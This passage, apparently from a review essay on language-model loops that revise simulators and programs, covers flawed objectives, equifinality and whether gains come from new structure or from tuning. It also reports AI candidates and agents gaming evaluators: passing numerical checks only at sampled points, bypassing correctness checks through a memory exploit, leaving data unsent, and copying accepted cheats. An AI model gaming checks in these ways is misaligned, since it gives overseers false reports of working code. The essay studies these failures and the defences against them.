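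When an optimiser refits the linear-drag program to the speeds at 1, 2 and 4 seconds, c falls from 0.49 to about 0.39 per second and the error falls from 2.0 to 1.1 m/s. The simulated body is now 1.0 m/s too slow at 1 second, 1.5 m/s too slow at 2 seconds and 0.6 m/s too fast at 4 seconds. Its terminal speed, which the evaluator never checks, has risen from the correct 20 m/s to 25 m/s. Ten seconds after release, the new program is 4.6 m/s too fast, whereas the old one was right to within 0.2 m/s.

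The run nearly halved the error by its own measure, but it made the simulator worse at predicting how hard the body lands after a long fall. A more thorough optimiser would only reach c = 0.39 sooner, because that value best fits those three times.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, ran into the same fault with scheduling code. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro revise policies for running computer systems, mostly scored in simulators. One task was to spread the work of a large neural network's many specialised parts, called experts, evenly over graphics processors. The objective rewarded an even load and a fast algorithm. One candidate balanced the load very well by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The researchers then added a rule that every expert must have at least one copy on some processor. They had presumably taken this for granted, which is usually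 why a score omits a requirement. A faster substitute objective, such as a short training run in place of a long one, also omits something, but the user knows what it is.

### Mechanisms that fit equally well

Suppose the evaluator scores only the terminal speed. Linear drag with c at 0.49 and quadratic drag with k at 0.0245 both give 20 m/s, so both get a perfect score. A body of the same size and shape but four times the mass speeds up until the drag force has quadrupled to match its weight. This happens at four times the original speed (80 m/s) under linear drag, but at only twice the original speed (40 m/s) under quadratic drag.

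Further trials cannot distinguish between the two laws, because both already have a perfect score and the objective does not measure how they differ. A single drop of the heavier body would distinguish between them, but dropping the original body again would not, even with a better instrument.

Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026), in *LLM-IDEA*, built a test for this situation into a discovery loop. Ordinary software, with no language model involved, computes the sensitivity matrix

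S_ij = ∂f_i/∂θ_j,

which gives the change in each predicted observation f_i for a small change in each constant θ_j. If some combination of changes to the constants leaves every observation the same, the rank of S is lower than the number of constants, and (except at unusual points) the data cannot determine them all. For the general drag law k·vⁿ, scored on terminal speed alone, there are two constants and one observation. Raising n by 0.1 and multiplying k by 0.74 leaves the terminal speed at 20 m/s.

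When progress stalls, the software reports one of three results: the data already determine the constants, so the language model should keep searching; the data are insufficient, but a better experiment of the same kind would fix that; or no experiment of that kind can help. The third result applies when the body is released from different heights and only its terminal speed is recorded. The loop should then stop and request different data, such as a speed early in the fall or measurements of a heavier body.

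Shetty and Braga-Neto applied the test to 62 systems from ODEBench, a collection of differential equations for testing discovery methods. The planned experiments determined the constants in 60 of them, and one more needed an extra starting condition. The last was a circuit with a resistor and a capacitor, whose constants could not be determined by any experiment the protocol allowed. Its charging time depends on the product of resistance and capacitance, so measuring that time cannot give the two values separately.

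The test examines only the constants in an equation someone has already proposed, not laws nobody has proposed, so the problem may not be as rare as those results suggest. The test is also local, meaning it checks only around one set of values, and Shetty and Braga-Neto give a published case in which such a check misses a second solution.

In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a model designs experiments in simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, then receives one grade for predicting motion and another for explaining the law in words. The best models found the correct explanation for about half the worlds within five attempts. Shetty and Braga-Neto found two worlds where the top explanation grade depends on a distinction that no permitted experiment can make. All 15 results that predicted motion accurately in those worlds failed on explanation. In worlds where the experiments could determine the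 answer, 5 of 9 accurate results failed too. The 15 failures come from only two worlds, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. The 5 of 9 may be the more useful warning, because in those cases the model could get adequate data and predicted motion accurately but still explained the physics wrongly.

Environmental modellers knew about this problem long before language models existed. The hydrologist Keith Beven popularised the word "equifinality" for it in the 1990s. A model that predicts river flow from rainfall may have a dozen constants for soil storage, drainage and evaporation, and very different combinations can reproduce the same flow record about equally well. In 1992 Beven and Andrew Binley proposed running the model with many random sets of constants, keeping all those that fit acceptably and reporting the spread of their predictions, instead of searching for one best set.

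Climate modellers also worry about compensating errors, which cancel in the data used to check a model but may not cancel elsewhere. In 2007 Jeffrey Kiehl compared climate models that had simulated the warming of the twentieth century. The total human influence on the Earth's energy balance differed between them by a factor of two, and the models with a weaker influence tended to be more sensitive to it. For example, if we ignore the ocean's slow response, a model that warms by 0.5 °C per watt per square metre under an influence of 1.6 watts per square metre gives 0.8 °C of past warming, and so does one that warms by 1.0 °C per watt under 0.8 watts. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, for which the two models predict 1.9 °C and 3.7 °C of warming.

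A revision loop makes equifinality worse, because it searches over the program's form as well as its constants. *G-Sim* (2025), a paper on a system that uses language models to build simulators, notes that a simple queue with a constant arrival rate and a more complex one whose rate varies over time can produce the same overall distribution of arrivals. If the evaluator receives only that distribution, even unlimited data will not show which version is right, although a manager deciding when to add staff needs to know.

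A harness with an archive could use Beven and Binley's method with fairly little extra work, by keeping the best candidate of each distinct form instead of one winner and running them all on situations outside the data. Where their predictions agree, the choice of law matters little, so the situations to measure next are those where the predictions differ most.

### Fitting a handful of measurements

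Suppose someone drops both bodies, but each reading is off by 1 m/s, so the instrument shows 21 and 39 m/s instead of 20 and 40. With both constants free, the law k·vⁿ fits the two readings exactly at n = 2.24. The quadratic law, which has only k to adjust, has an error of at least 0.95 m/s. The wrong exponent therefore gets a perfect score, but for a body of sixteen times the original mass it predicts 72 m/s, whereas the quadratic law predicts 79 and the true value is 80.

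Accurate new readings of the first two bodies would be enough to reveal the mistake, because the quadratic law misses their true speeds by 0.2 and 0.4 m/s, while the fitted exponent misses each by 1 m/s. New readings would not have helped when the evaluator scored one terminal speed and both laws predicted it correctly, so the useful check depends on which fault is present.

In another task, Cheng and colleagues scored policies for running jobs on cheap cloud machines that the provider may withdraw at any time. When the evaluator used only one availability pattern, the resulting policies did worse on unseen workloads. Including varied patterns reduced the problem.

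Detailed feedback can also encourage this kind of fitting. The loop reduced costs by 7.7% when given only the total cost, by 13.0% when also given the five worst scenarios, and by 10.2% when given a full breakdown of every scenario. Cheng and colleagues attribute the fall from 13.0% to 10.2% to overfitting. This seems plausible, though the model may also have handled the longer prompt less well. The risk of overfitting is greater for a simulator fitted to a few dozen recordings, and overfitting probably explains part of SimAuthor's sharp drop on held-out pulse recordings.

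### Candidates that exploit the evaluator

Suppose an evaluator averages the error in the falling body's speed over whichever times a candidate program reports. A program that reports only the speed at release would get a perfect score, because that speed is zero under any law. The language model need not intend to exploit this flaw. If one candidate in a hundred does so by accident, the harness will select it.

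Numerical checks are especially easy to exploit. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve's searches. Some problems required a function to satisfy a condition everywhere, such as never being negative, but the evaluator tested it only at a finite set of points. The search found functions that met the condition at those points but not everywhere. Evaluators that relied on cheap language models also had loopholes. An evaluator that checks conservation of mass only at a simulator's saved time steps would similarly miss violations between those steps.

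In the best-known case, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system in February 2025 that wrote code for graphics processors, and it reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the programs and found that they had exploited the evaluation code. Sakana acknowledged, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, that a memory exploit had let a number of candidates avoid the correctness check. The company's own evaluator had missed the fault, although a speed-up of 100 times was itself a reason to check the programs.

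More recent cases involve simulators directly. In one of Cheng and colleagues' tasks, the model was supposed to improve only the function that chooses routes for copying data between clouds. But it could rewrite the whole file, and it produced a program that left some of the data unsent, which cut the apparent cost by 90%. In another task, it deleted the variable that held a processor's memory limit, and the program caught the resulting error and carried on as if there were no limit. In both tasks, the simulator was part of the evaluator and the model was revising a policy. When the model revises the simulator itself, the code that compares the simulator's output with the data needs protection from the model's edits.

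Mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve now treat such failures as a routine part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 of them over three months and more than 2,300 experiments. Earlier users had seen candidate programs score highly by returning an unexpected type of data. The interface therefore includes a second model that scans each set-up for known loopholes, and a test stage where users can inspect results before starting a long run.

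How often models exploit flawed scoring varies widely with the model and the task. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,968 tasks for AI agents and found that frontier models, given only the task description, could exploit the scoring of 323 (16%). In a small replication with OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* found exploits in all 10 runs of a training-optimisation task. Clearer instructions made no difference, but one that described the situation more fully reduced the count to 3 in 10.

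Models do not always take an opportunity to exploit the evaluator, however. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) audited 90 runs of a program-search system. Of 131 failed evaluations, 120 returned error messages that revealed where the evaluator's file was stored, but no candidate used the information. In two runs, the model deliberately used failed evaluations to retrieve computed values. No run reconstructed the hidden test cases. In one, the model claimed to have done so, but its values matched the real ones only 1.1% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

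### How one accepted exploit spreads

Many harnesses show the model earlier candidates that scored well, so a candidate that exploits a flaw in the objective can become an example to follow. If the harness also picks that candidate as a parent most of the time because of its inflated score, most later candidates will descend from it.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, mostly with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, that measured how readily agents copy such an example. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade special-casing the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if its code passed the faulty test by breaking these rules.

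The set-up resembles fitting a simulator to data that contain a recording error. If someone recorded a speed of 15 m/s as 25, a candidate simulator with a special case for that moment can match the wrong value, which the correct drag law cannot do.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% cheated once the record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Telling agents in one sentence of the instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted was enough to start the cheating. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated before seeing any cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such sentence.

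Rejecting cheats only partly prevented agents from copying them. In one experiment, a second model reviewed submissions and approved only 1 cheat in 172, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats in the record copied the approach. In another, a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents copy an accepted cheat because its acceptance acts as permission and its code supplies a working method. Rejection removes the permission, but agents can still see the method.

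A harness should therefore probably delete an exploit from the prompts as well as lower its score, though Vaid did not test deletion. The harness in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) partly does this. After a candidate passes evaluation, a separate agent reads its code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. If the agent flags an exploit, the harness never uses that candidate as a parent.

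Starting the model afresh for each proposal may also help. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. SimAuthor's separate calls resemble this handover to a fresh agent, while an agent that runs *autoresearch* all night is more like one that continues the same conversation.

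Models differed sharply, and Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rules and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for simulators. The experiments with a planted cheat also don't measure how often a first exploit arises in ordinary runs.

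### Changing the objective

Scoring several quantities is the obvious remedy for an omission. The table does this for three versions of the falling-body program.

| Drag law | Error at 1, 2 and 4 s (m/s) | Terminal speed (m/s) | Terminal speed at four times the mass (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, c = 0.49 | 2.0 | 20 | 80 |
| Linear, c = 0.39 | 1.1 | 25 | 101 |
| Quadratic, k = 0.0245 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
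| True body | – | 20 | 40 |

No value of c makes the linear law right in even the first two columns at once. When tuning improves one measure only by worsening another, that is a good sign that the law's form is wrong. This trade-off is visible only if the harness reports the measures separately.

Most loops need one number to rank candidates, though, and combining the measures means deciding how much of one is worth giving up for another. Cheng and colleagues found this hard when they had to weigh an even load against a fast algorithm. For a task that reorders database tables so that a language model can reuse earlier work, their formula was

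score = 0.95 × hit rate + 0.05/(1 + runtime).

It is easy to lose track of what a combined score rewards. The paper calls its score an equally weighted average, but the formula is not one. If runtime is measured in seconds, cutting it from 10 to 2 counts as much as raising the hit rate by 1.3 percentage points.

Physical constraints can reject candidates regardless of their score. *Perceptual Self-Reflection in Agentic Physics Simulation Code Generation* (2026) points out that ordinary software tests do not check for physically impossible behaviour. For the falling body, the evaluator could require drag to be zero at rest and always to oppose the motion. That would exclude some bad fits, but linear and quadratic drag would both pass. Constraints on structure can narrow the choice further. *G-Sim* gives the example of requiring a patient's severity to depend on risk factors and never on staff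 schedules. However, a mistaken rule would stop the loop from finding the right mechanism.

Held-out data work best as a check when they come from a different regime than the data used for fitting. If the evaluator sets aside random moments from the same drop, a candidate that fits the rest will usually fit those too. Setting aside the heavier body tests whether the law also holds for a different mass. Shetty and Braga-Neto make the stronger point that if no experiment of a given kind can distinguish two sets of constants, no score computed from such experiments can either, however much data the user holds back.

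Held-out data also become a less reliable check when people reuse them to revise the set-up. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a typical workflow with AlphaEvolve at Google. The team designed a set-up, ran a small search, looked at held-out measures, worked out why they lagged behind the optimised ones, and launched a larger search. This is sensible practice, and it catches faults before the larger search. But people who repeatedly change the set-up after looking at the same held-out data gradually fit it to those data, which is another reason to reserve a separate test set for the final report.

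A second evaluator, hidden from the model and written separately, is the most direct protection against exploits. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests. *EvilGenie* (2025) compared several ways of detecting exploits in programming tasks, including held-out tests, language-model judges and checks for edited test files. How useful each method was depended on whether the aim was to limit the damage or to find every instance. If both evaluators for a simulator use the same faulty recordings, or both average over time, they will miss the same errors. Once the harness uses the hidden score to choose parents, the search optimises that score too.

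Limiting what the model can edit prevents some exploits without anyone having to detect them. Cheng and colleagues saw more exploits, and subtler ones, when the model could rewrite whole files than when it made small edits to marked sections. They recommend starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. This restriction has a drawback for simulators, because a new mechanism may need a new state variable, different initial conditions and extra output. It is better to keep the editable part large enough for these changes and run the comparison code as a separate program.

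Zhong and colleagues propose finding loopholes in advance by having one agent attack an evaluator while another repairs it. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), however, observes that each fix tends to be followed by new gaming in some respect that nobody was monitoring, and argues that the cause is structural. An evaluator that checks only a simulator's outputs will always leave some such gap, because the aim is a correct mechanism. Repairs can still make the easiest way to get a high score involve less gaming.

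Sometimes a person finds the fault only after the run has started. Suppose the falling-body evaluator has scored terminal speed alone for 60 trials, and someone replaces it with the speeds at 1, 2 and 4 seconds. The best stored candidate, with linear drag, has an error of 0 under the old objective. A new candidate with quadratic drag and k at 0.026, slightly too high, has an error of 0.3 m/s under the new one. A harness that compares these errors will keep the linear law, even though its error under the new objective is 2.0 m/s.

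Every stored candidate therefore needs a new score before the search continues. For a simulator that takes 20 minutes to run, re-scoring 100 candidates takes 33 hours of processor time. The harness must also discard anything it derived from the old scores, such as its estimate of noise, its count of trials without improvement and any notes for the model about which ideas worked. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording the version of the evaluator with every adopted and rejected candidate, which at least makes it possible to detect a mixture of old and new scores.

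Re-scoring does not undo the selections the harness made under the old objective. After 60 trials, the archive may hold dozens of refinements of linear drag and one undeveloped attempt at anything else. If the fault was small, re-scoring and carrying on is reasonable. If it determined which candidates became parents, starting again from the original program, with the better ideas listed in the prompt, is usually safer than continuing from the re-scored archive.

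## New structure or better tuning: how it is measured and what was found

A gain that holds up under a corrected evaluator and on new data may come from better constants or from a change in the program's form. A numerical optimiser might have found better constants with fewer runs and no language model. A change in form amounts to a hypothesis about how the system works, which an expert can examine. Researchers have tried to distinguish the two by labelling the edits in a finished run, by repeating the run with structural edits forbidden, and by tuning one fixed program as well as possible. These methods can give very different answers for the same run.

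### Three measures of one run

Suppose a run starts with a linear drag law and a coefficient c of 0.49 per second, which gives an overall error of 2.04 m/s for the speeds at 1, 2 and 4 seconds. The run ends with the correct quadratic law and an error of zero.

New structure's contribution can be measured by labelling each edit as structural or tuning, then adding up the gains from the structural edits. That total depends on which constant the model happened to write with each new law.

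| k in the structural edit | Error just after it (m/s) | Structural share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0245 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.026 | 0.30 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | about −210% |

In the last two cases, later changes to k remove the remaining error, so the rest of the improvement counts as tuning. The final program is the same in all three cases. The labels also don't measure how well the old law would have done with a better c.

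A tuning-only control run addresses that by giving the same agent the same number of trials but letting it change only c. If the agent finds the best value, about 0.39, the error falls to 1.07 m/s, so tuning accounts for 48% of the gain and the new law for 52%. But if it tunes badly and stops at c = 0.45, the error is still 1.53 m/s, and the study will attribute 75% of the gain to the new law.

The tuning ceiling replaces the agent in the control with a numerical optimiser. Pelleriti and colleagues write a program as s(θ), a structure s with constants θ, and define the tuning gap as

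Δ(s₀) = f_final − max_θ f(s₀(θ)),

where f_final is the loop's final score and the second term is the best score that tuning can reach with one fixed structure, s₀. For an error, where lower is better, the subtraction is reversed, so the falling body's tuning gap is 1.07 − 0 = 1.07 m/s. No value of c can close it. A gap of zero or less means that tuning would have done as well as the whole loop.

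In practice the ceiling is an estimate, and an optimiser that stops too early makes the gap look too large. The gap also depends on which constants the optimiser can adjust. If drag were written as `k * v**n`, for example, the optimiser could tune `n` and the gap would vanish. All these measures rely on the score being valid, so an edit that exploits the evaluator counts as a structural success.

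### What the edits in EvoTrace did

EvoTrace, which Pelleriti and colleagues released in May 2026, records 121 runs of 100 iterations each on 16 tasks. The runs used four program-search frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) and five language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and a DeepSeek reasoning model. Six tasks are mathematical, such as placing points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. The other ten are optimisation problems from the AtCoder programming contests. None of the programs simulates a physical system.

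A language model gave each edit one or more of nine labels. One of the researchers labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's answers, and the two matched exactly on 74.5% of those edits. Hyperparameter tuning was the most common label. Architectural changes, which replace a core part of the algorithm with a different approach, were much rarer but had 1.55 times the odds of raising the score. That advantage is modest; if other edits raise the score 20% of the time, architectural changes would raise it about 28% of the time. Adding or removing an external library had a much higher odds ratio, 3.58, but that figure comes from only 104 edits, and this was the one label on which the researcher and the model agreed poorly.

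An odds ratio measures how often an edit helped, regardless of how much. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that most of the gains come from types of edit that the search rarely makes. But in their data on the edits leading to each run's final program, tuning is 1.27 times as common as in the search overall, and they do not list architectural change as overrepresented. Two-thirds of all edits carry at least two labels, so many winning edits probably both added a component and changed some constants.

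How much a model tunes also depends on whether the harness requests patches or a whole program. On one contest problem, when the DeepSeek model wrote patches, 20% of the code lines it changed were old lines with new numbers, compared with 2% when it rewrote the whole program. The figure for Gemini 3 Flash was 44%. A count of tuning edits therefore partly reflects the reply format.

In a typical run, about 30% of the lines that the model added had appeared earlier in the same lineage and been deleted, and this share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. In one run, the model changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the original value within five iterations, then removed and restored it again. Restoring a line can be sensible if deleting it did harm. The 30% may also overstate exact repetition, because the paper's main text describes all the repeated lines as identical, while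 its appendix includes lines that differ only in their numbers, comments or spacing.

Pelleriti and colleagues also checked whether breakthroughs were repeatable. For each of 36 edits that had set a new best score, they sent the original prompt to a language model ten more times. The replies nearly always ran, were almost never the same program, and had a median score 0.76 times the original edit's. The researchers take this as evidence that the gain is broadly reproducible, but the ratio compares total scores, not improvements over the parent program that was edited. If the parent scored 0.90 and the breakthrough 1.00, a replay at 0.76 would score below the parent. The result is just as compatible with breakthroughs being lucky draws.

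### Tuning a program from the middle of a run

To estimate tuning ceilings, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from partway through runs on the mathematical tasks. In a single call, the DeepSeek model chose up to eight constants in each program and proposed a range for each. A Bayesian optimiser then had 24 evaluations to find better values. It improved 22 of the programs, left 8 unchanged and did worse on 6, presumably because the original constants were not among the 24 settings it tried.

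Tuning matched or beat the best score the run eventually reached on 13 of the 15 programs compared, by a median of 0.025. In one run on the triangle problem, 100 iterations of the loop reached 0.521, while tuning a program from partway through the run reached 0.886.

The later iterations of these runs were evidently a slow way to tune constants. A loop might, for example, find quadratic drag by midnight, with k at 0.026, and spend the rest of the night adjusting k when an optimiser could have fitted it in twenty runs. But the result does not show that the whole gain came from tuning, because a mid-run program already contains whatever structure the loop had found by then. Testing that would require the ceilings of the starting programs, which Pelleriti and colleagues do not report. The optimiser could also raise the number of restarts or iterations in a program, in some cases tenfold, so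 some tuned programs may have done better by searching for longer.

On the contest problems, it was also unclear whether the gains were real, because AtCoder judges entries on hidden test cases. Pelleriti and colleagues re-scored 30 runs on those cases and reported that the hidden score rose in 9 runs, fell in 9 and did not change in 12, although the visible score had improved. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests and ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610. A tuning gap computed from the visible scores would have counted both runs as improvements.

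### Forbidding structural edits

*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, March 2026) centres on a tuning-only control. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 revised a version of the *autoresearch* script on English web text, protein sequences, and SMILES strings, which write a molecule as a line of characters (ethanol is CCO). In one condition the agent could change anything in the script. In the control, its instructions allowed it to change only settings such as learning rates, batch size and the training schedule, not the network. A third condition drew network designs at random without changing those settings. Each condition had three to five runs of about 100 five-minute trials, and the whole study included 3,106 trials.

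On English, the starting script scored 1.153 bits per byte. The agent restricted to tuning lowered this to 1.147 and the free agent lowered it to 1.123, so structural edits account for 81% of the gain. On SMILES, the starting score was about 0.596, and the free agent did worse than the restricted one, reaching 0.586 compared with 0.581. The same calculation puts the contribution of structural edits at −51%. On proteins, the results were too close to separate the conditions.

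On SMILES, the restricted agent reached good scores significantly sooner, but the difference in final scores could easily be chance (p = 0.25). Wijaya's explanation is that the default network was already nearly right for such short, regular strings, so redesigning it took time away from tuning.

The English result is firmer, but it's less clear that the language model was responsible for it. Over the whole search, the free agent had no significant advantage over random network designs with default settings. The study counted depth and width as structure, and a random draw can find a better depth. Wijaya had also cut the network from 50 million to 8.6 million parameters to suit a smaller graphics processor, without re-optimising its other proportions, which left room for structural edits to help.

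The edits that helped in every domain were mostly known techniques, including grouped-query attention, which shares some of the attention computation between heads, and gated layers. Both are standard in large language models. Wijaya counts all 41 of the agent's innovations as universal because moving them to another kind of data made the score less than 1% worse. That is a loose test, since the agent's entire gain on English was 2.6%. The best network designed for proteins scored 0.8% worse on English than the one designed for English, a loss equal to about 30% of that gain.

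A five-minute trial is also an imperfect guide to which structure is best. Wijaya trained 20 random designs on SMILES for five minutes and for two hours, and the two rankings correlated at ρ = 0.54 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). Five minutes is probably enough to reject a bad design, but not to choose between two good ones.

A more recent control is less open to the suspicion that the agent tuned badly, because an algorithm chose the setting values. In *Automating ML for Science* (October 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 worked for 12 hours on eight processors to improve machine-learning programs for scientific problems. In the control, it had the same time but could only run random search or TPE (one of the optimisers that Ferreira and colleagues tested) over the exposed settings. Tuning recovered about half of the unrestricted gain on two benchmarks and only a small fraction on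 the others. On one chemistry benchmark, the unrestricted agent replaced the main network, which no setting could do. Ten of the study's 20 starting programs were already tuned configurations from the original papers, which helps explain why further tuning gained so little.

### Li's 94%

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) reports some of the strongest apparent evidence that agents find new structures rather than just tune existing ones. Over 27 days, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran 10,469 experiments on recognising collisions in dashcam videos. Li finds that the choice of architecture explains 94% of the variance in performance, and concludes that the agents were doing genuine architecture search.

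The 94% comes from grouping 838 experiments into 12 combinations of backbone (a pretrained network that turns video frames into numbers) and encoder (a smaller network that interprets the sequence). Li then computes

η² = Σ n_g(m_g − m)² / Σ (y_i − m)²,

where y_i is the score of experiment i, m is the overall mean, and m_g and n_g are the mean and size of group g. The statistic is high when scores differ much more between groups than within them.

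That describes the options the agents tried, but doesn't show how the best score improved. Suppose a falling-body run tries ten programs with no drag, each with an error of 11.9 m/s, and ten with linear drag, whose errors fall from 2.04 to 1.07 as the loop tunes c. The drag law then explains more than 99% of the variance, yet every improvement within the linear group came from tuning c, without any new law.

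Li's own checks support this. When each group contributes ten experiments, the 94% falls to 50%. Among experiments with the best backbone, V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explains only 3.5% of the variance. To confirm the finding, Li used a second collision dataset, where architecture explained 75%. But the 31 configurations in that test were drawn at random, not chosen by a language model. Since the statistic can be high without an agent, a high value isn't evidence of what an agent did.

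The agents also chose mainly from options that Li had defined: six backbones, five encoders, four ways of pooling the results over time and a range of training settings, which make 108,000 combinations. They settled on the right backbone, which is useful, but a conventional optimiser can search a list of backbones just as it searches a list of batch sizes. The agents went beyond Li's options once, by joining the outputs of three backbones, and the best of more than 50 variants of that idea ranked tenth.

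Much of the progress came from repairs to the software. Between 25 and 27 February, people found and fixed four bugs, and the best average precision (a measure of detection accuracy, at most 1) rose from 0.848 to 0.9245 in jumps that coincided with the fixes. One bug had caused the program to evaluate 8,730 experiments on contaminated test data. Two others had made it ignore the chosen loss function and pooling method, so for most of the campaign the agents were comparing options that had no effect.

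Li reports two conflicting best scores. The highest score of the campaign is given as 0.9245, but in the comparison of search methods the agents reach 0.985 only 50 experiments after the last fix. Both can be correct only if they come from different data. Li calls 0.9245 a validation score, but the appendix mentions test scores for the top configurations. The likeliest explanation is that 0.9245 is a test score, from 139 videos kept apart, and 0.985 is a validation score, from the 177 videos that guided the search. Li never confirms this. If so, 0.9245 is the better estimate of performance, because 0.985 is inflated by being the highest of many scores on the same few videos.

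The 0.985 still matters for one claim, that the agents beat random search, which reached 0.965 after 50 experiments. But the random search started from nothing, whereas the agents started after about 7,500 earlier experiments, though faulty code had spoiled many of those. Li also appears to have a stake in Orze, the open-source software that ran the campaign, because Li's contact address includes its name. Li may still be right, but the paper's central statistic does not support its title.

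### The same edit under two labels

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed a single agent, built on an unnamed frontier model, through about 100 experiments over ten weeks. Its task was to improve an unusual image classifier that compares channels of features instead of patches of the image. The classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, rose from 69.67% to 96.59%.

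The first edit, which added a small feed-forward network to each attention block, supplied 79.5% of that gain. The starting code already had a setting for the size of these networks, apparently at zero, and the agent added them by changing numbers. The study therefore recorded the edit as a configuration change, though most people would call it structural. As a result, its count of code edits attributes none of the largest gain to structure. An optimiser with access to that setting could have found the same change.

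The agent had stalled after 42 experiments when Safdar and Saadeldin gave it access to research papers, authorised code changes and asked for ideas grounded in the literature. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%. The next 21 experiments added about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.0 from the previous 29. The three changes were made at the same time, so it's unclear which mattered. Most of the later gains were tiny, and six of the accepted edits on CIFAR-10 improved accuracy by 0.05 points or less, which could be luck.

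Allowing the agent to make structural changes did not guarantee progress. In the last phase, on the much larger ImageNet collection, all 18 experiments were structural, but only two succeeded, for a total gain of 0.26 points. During this phase the agent called in its notes for a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but it next proposed another variation on the current design. Safdar and Saadeldin mainly blame the keep-or-revert rule, which rewards small steps, but they did not test a different rule.

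Another borderline case is *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, May 2026), in which separate agents worked on architecture, optimisation, data and other areas, all running Claude Opus 4.7. Over 1,197 trials, the agents cut the loss of a very small language model by 0.81%, shortened the training of an image classifier by 4.6%, and raised the CORE score of a 12-layer nanochat model by 38.7%, from 0.1618 to 0.2244.

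The nanochat gain began with a change to the attention pattern, from mostly short-range layers to long-range ones throughout, which let every layer use a faster routine. The agents used the time saved to train on more text, raising the planned amount per parameter from 12 to 100 and later to 130. The first large increase alone accounted for 0.0334 of the 0.0626 gain in CORE. Ning and colleagues present the attention change as a rewrite of the program, but Ferreira and colleagues included the attention pattern among their 14 tunable settings. The amount of training text is a constant by any definition, though the faster routine made the larger amounts feasible. Ning and colleagues did not run a tuning-only control, which could have shown how much of the 38.7% needed a language model.

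Architecture proposals made up 157 of the trials, or 13.1%. Trials were classified by the specialist that submitted them, so this count misses structural edits from the other specialists. It also includes failed trials, so 13.1% is the share of attempts, not the share of the improvement that came from architecture changes.

Their most useful control removed the agents' access to the shared history of trials. On the small language model, agents with the history made 16 improvements in 200 attempts. Agents without it made 3, and went 125 trials without another success. About 61% of their trials exceeded the evaluation time limit, compared with 19% with the history, because they couldn't tell how close the program already was to the limit. Each condition had only one run, but the difference is large. A loop that keeps no record of its failures may seem unable to find new structure when it is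 really wasting most of its trials.

### Whether the new structure is a new idea

A structural edit can be new to the program but already known in the field. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined the best solutions from 252 pairings of a model with a task in AI development. Most of these solutions combined established techniques. When agents departed from standard practice, they exploited a loophole in the evaluation more often than they produced a valid new method. The few original solutions did not come mainly from the highest-scoring models.

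Novelty matters less when improving a simulator than when searching for an unknown law. Quadratic drag is centuries old, but a user whose program lacks it still wants it added. A known mechanism also has outside evidence to support it.

More structural edits also don't necessarily produce better results. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) compared a research agent with and without special training on 100 matched pairs of attempts to improve a network under a fixed computing budget. The trained agent changed the network's computation, not just its settings, in 73% of attempts, against 60% for the untrained one. It did better in 55 of the 100 pairs, which could easily be chance. It was also more likely to persist with an idea despite contrary evidence (26% against 10%), and one of its bolder designs did well on the score used during the search but failed on the final one.

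The stated goal can change the kind of structure agents find. In *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), agents told to get the best results from a limited number of parameters reused the same layers, with separate adjustments at each pass. Agents given training or inference targets found improvements in memory use and in the underlying software. The searches produced 32 distinct findings, of which 20 counted as improvements.

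There is still little evidence from stronger models. The tuning-only controls used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have replaced. Prime Intellect's August contest covered several newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, but it had no tuning-only condition, so it is unknown how much of these models' improvement came from new structure and how much from tuning.

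### Why the studies disagree

The results look less contradictory once we compare what tuning was allowed to change and which program it started from.

| Study | Starting program | What tuning could change | What tuning achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
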